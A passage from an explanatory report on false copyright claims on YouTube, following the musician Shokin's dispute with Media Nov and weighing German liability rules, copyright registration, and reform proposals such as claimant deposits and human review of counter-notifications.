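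Its complaint procedure mentions removed and blocked works but not diverted advertising income, which was Murphy Campbell's problem. *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* (Grosse Ruse-Khan, 2020) argues that diverted income deserves more attention, because Content ID claimants take the income far more often than they block the video. The Digital Services Act does cover restrictions on a user's ability to earn money.

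Germany's version of the copyright rules is unusually useful against false claims. Anyone who gets a platform to block a public-domain work, or who claims another person's work as their own to get it blocked, must compensate the user if the false claim was intentional or negligent. An Irish court would also enforce a German judgment without the difficulties a US one faces. It is unclear whether a German court would apply this rule to an American whose video was taken down worldwide after a request under US law, but it would be worth asking a German lawyer.

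### What YouTube can do to a claimant

YouTube warns people who use its removal form that it can suspend their accounts for submitting false information. Section 512(f) requires proof of what a company knew, but YouTube can enforce its own rules without that proof. For a business with 500 channels, losing its accounts would be much worse than paying nominal damages.

YouTube has not announced any sanction against Media Nov. It may not have investigated, since the withdrawal had already ended the case. Shokin can still report the company for abuse, but as the early warnings about MediaMuv showed, one report may achieve little. Similar complaints from other uploaders would make a stronger case, particularly if they showed that Media Nov had claimed several recordings without naming a work it owned.

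### What musicians can prepare in advance

Registering a recording with the US Copyright Office costs less than $100. A musician doesn't need to register before filing a counter-notification or suing for misrepresentation, but registration gives her an official certificate with her name on it to show a reviewer. If she registers within five years of publication, a US court will presume that the facts on the certificate are true unless someone proves otherwise. Shokin's recording may be too old for this, in which case a judge would decide how much weight to give the certificate.

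The Copyright Office does not investigate who sang on a recording, so a registration certificate alone cannot settle a dispute. Original files are better evidence, because a person who copied a song from YouTube would have the finished version but probably not the unused takes, separate vocal tracks or project file. Dates on a computer are easy to change, so the SoundCloud upload date is valuable because another company recorded it.

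Registration matters more for suing people who use the recording without permission. The owner of a US work normally has to register it before suing for infringement. To claim statutory damages and legal fees, the owner generally has to register before the infringement starts or within three months of publication. Registration would have helped Shokin against whoever put her voice into "Folk Legends".

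Shokin should keep her agreement with Loopmasters, especially any clause saying she still owns the recording. If another claim arrives, she can ask YouTube for a copy of the removal request and have a lawyer submit the counter-notification, which may keep her home address out of it. Arts organisations in several US cities offer musicians free or cheap legal help.

### Proposals for reform

Critics of the present system have proposed checking claimants' identities, making false claims more expensive and requiring people to review appeals.

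Identity checks would help against claimants like Brady and Minor. They might also have stopped the anonymous notice that made Google remove Press Gazette's investigation from its search results. Techdirt traces that notice only to a sender called "US Hub". Identity checks would probably not have helped Shokin, because Media Nov is a registered company and used its own name. To catch a false claim like Media Nov's, YouTube would need to ask which work the claimant owns and see some evidence of ownership.

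A deposit would put more pressure on careless companies. Suppose each removal request required a $20 deposit, which the claimant would lose if the request was wrong. A company that sent 5,000 requests a month would lose $1,000 if 1% were wrong and $30,000 if 30% were wrong. But it would have $100,000 tied up if YouTube held each deposit for a month, and someone would have to decide which requests were wrong. Taking the deposit whenever a claimant didn't sue after a counter-notification would be simple but unfair, because many people with good claims can't afford a lawsuit.

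Legislators could instead set a fixed minimum payment for false notices, or make claimants liable for negligence, as Germany does. Adopting Judge Smith's reading of "knowingly" would be a smaller change. It would not penalize honest mistakes, but a company would be liable if it told YouTube it had a good-faith belief when it knew nobody had checked. This seems the best fit for automated requests, though Shokin would still have had to find out how Media Nov worked.

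Human review of counter-notifications would require a fairly small staff. At 15 minutes each, the 267,000 filed in 2025 would take 66,750 hours, or about 37 full-time employees. Giving the same attention to all 12.8 million Content ID disputes would take nearly 1,800 employees. A person could still make the same mistake as a program. Forwarding every complete counter-notification to the claimant, as the DMCA envisages, might help more. Claimants would then receive up to five times as many as they apparently do now.

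Rights holders object that they already bear too much of the burden. Creative First complains that copyright owners have to file a cumbersome form "every single time" a pirated copy appears, and compares the work to Whac-A-Mole. CreativeFuture (2022) cites the Copyright Office's conclusion that the balance Congress intended in the DMCA has been "tilted askew" against creators. Requiring claimants to pay a deposit or pass a long identity check could let a leaked album or film spread for days while its owner completed the paperwork. Small labels and individual musicians would suffer most, since they have less money and no legal department. Shokin herself might need to act quickly if someone uploaded her recording as their own.

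Delay can harm uploaders too. In comments to the US House of Representatives, EFF (2020) lists a political debate that baseless copyright claims made inaccessible, and Channel 781 lost its account just before an election. One compromise would be to keep removals fast but ask the claimant for proof once the uploader files a counter-notification. Uploaders contest only about one in ten removals made through YouTube's public form, so rights holders would have no extra work in the rest.
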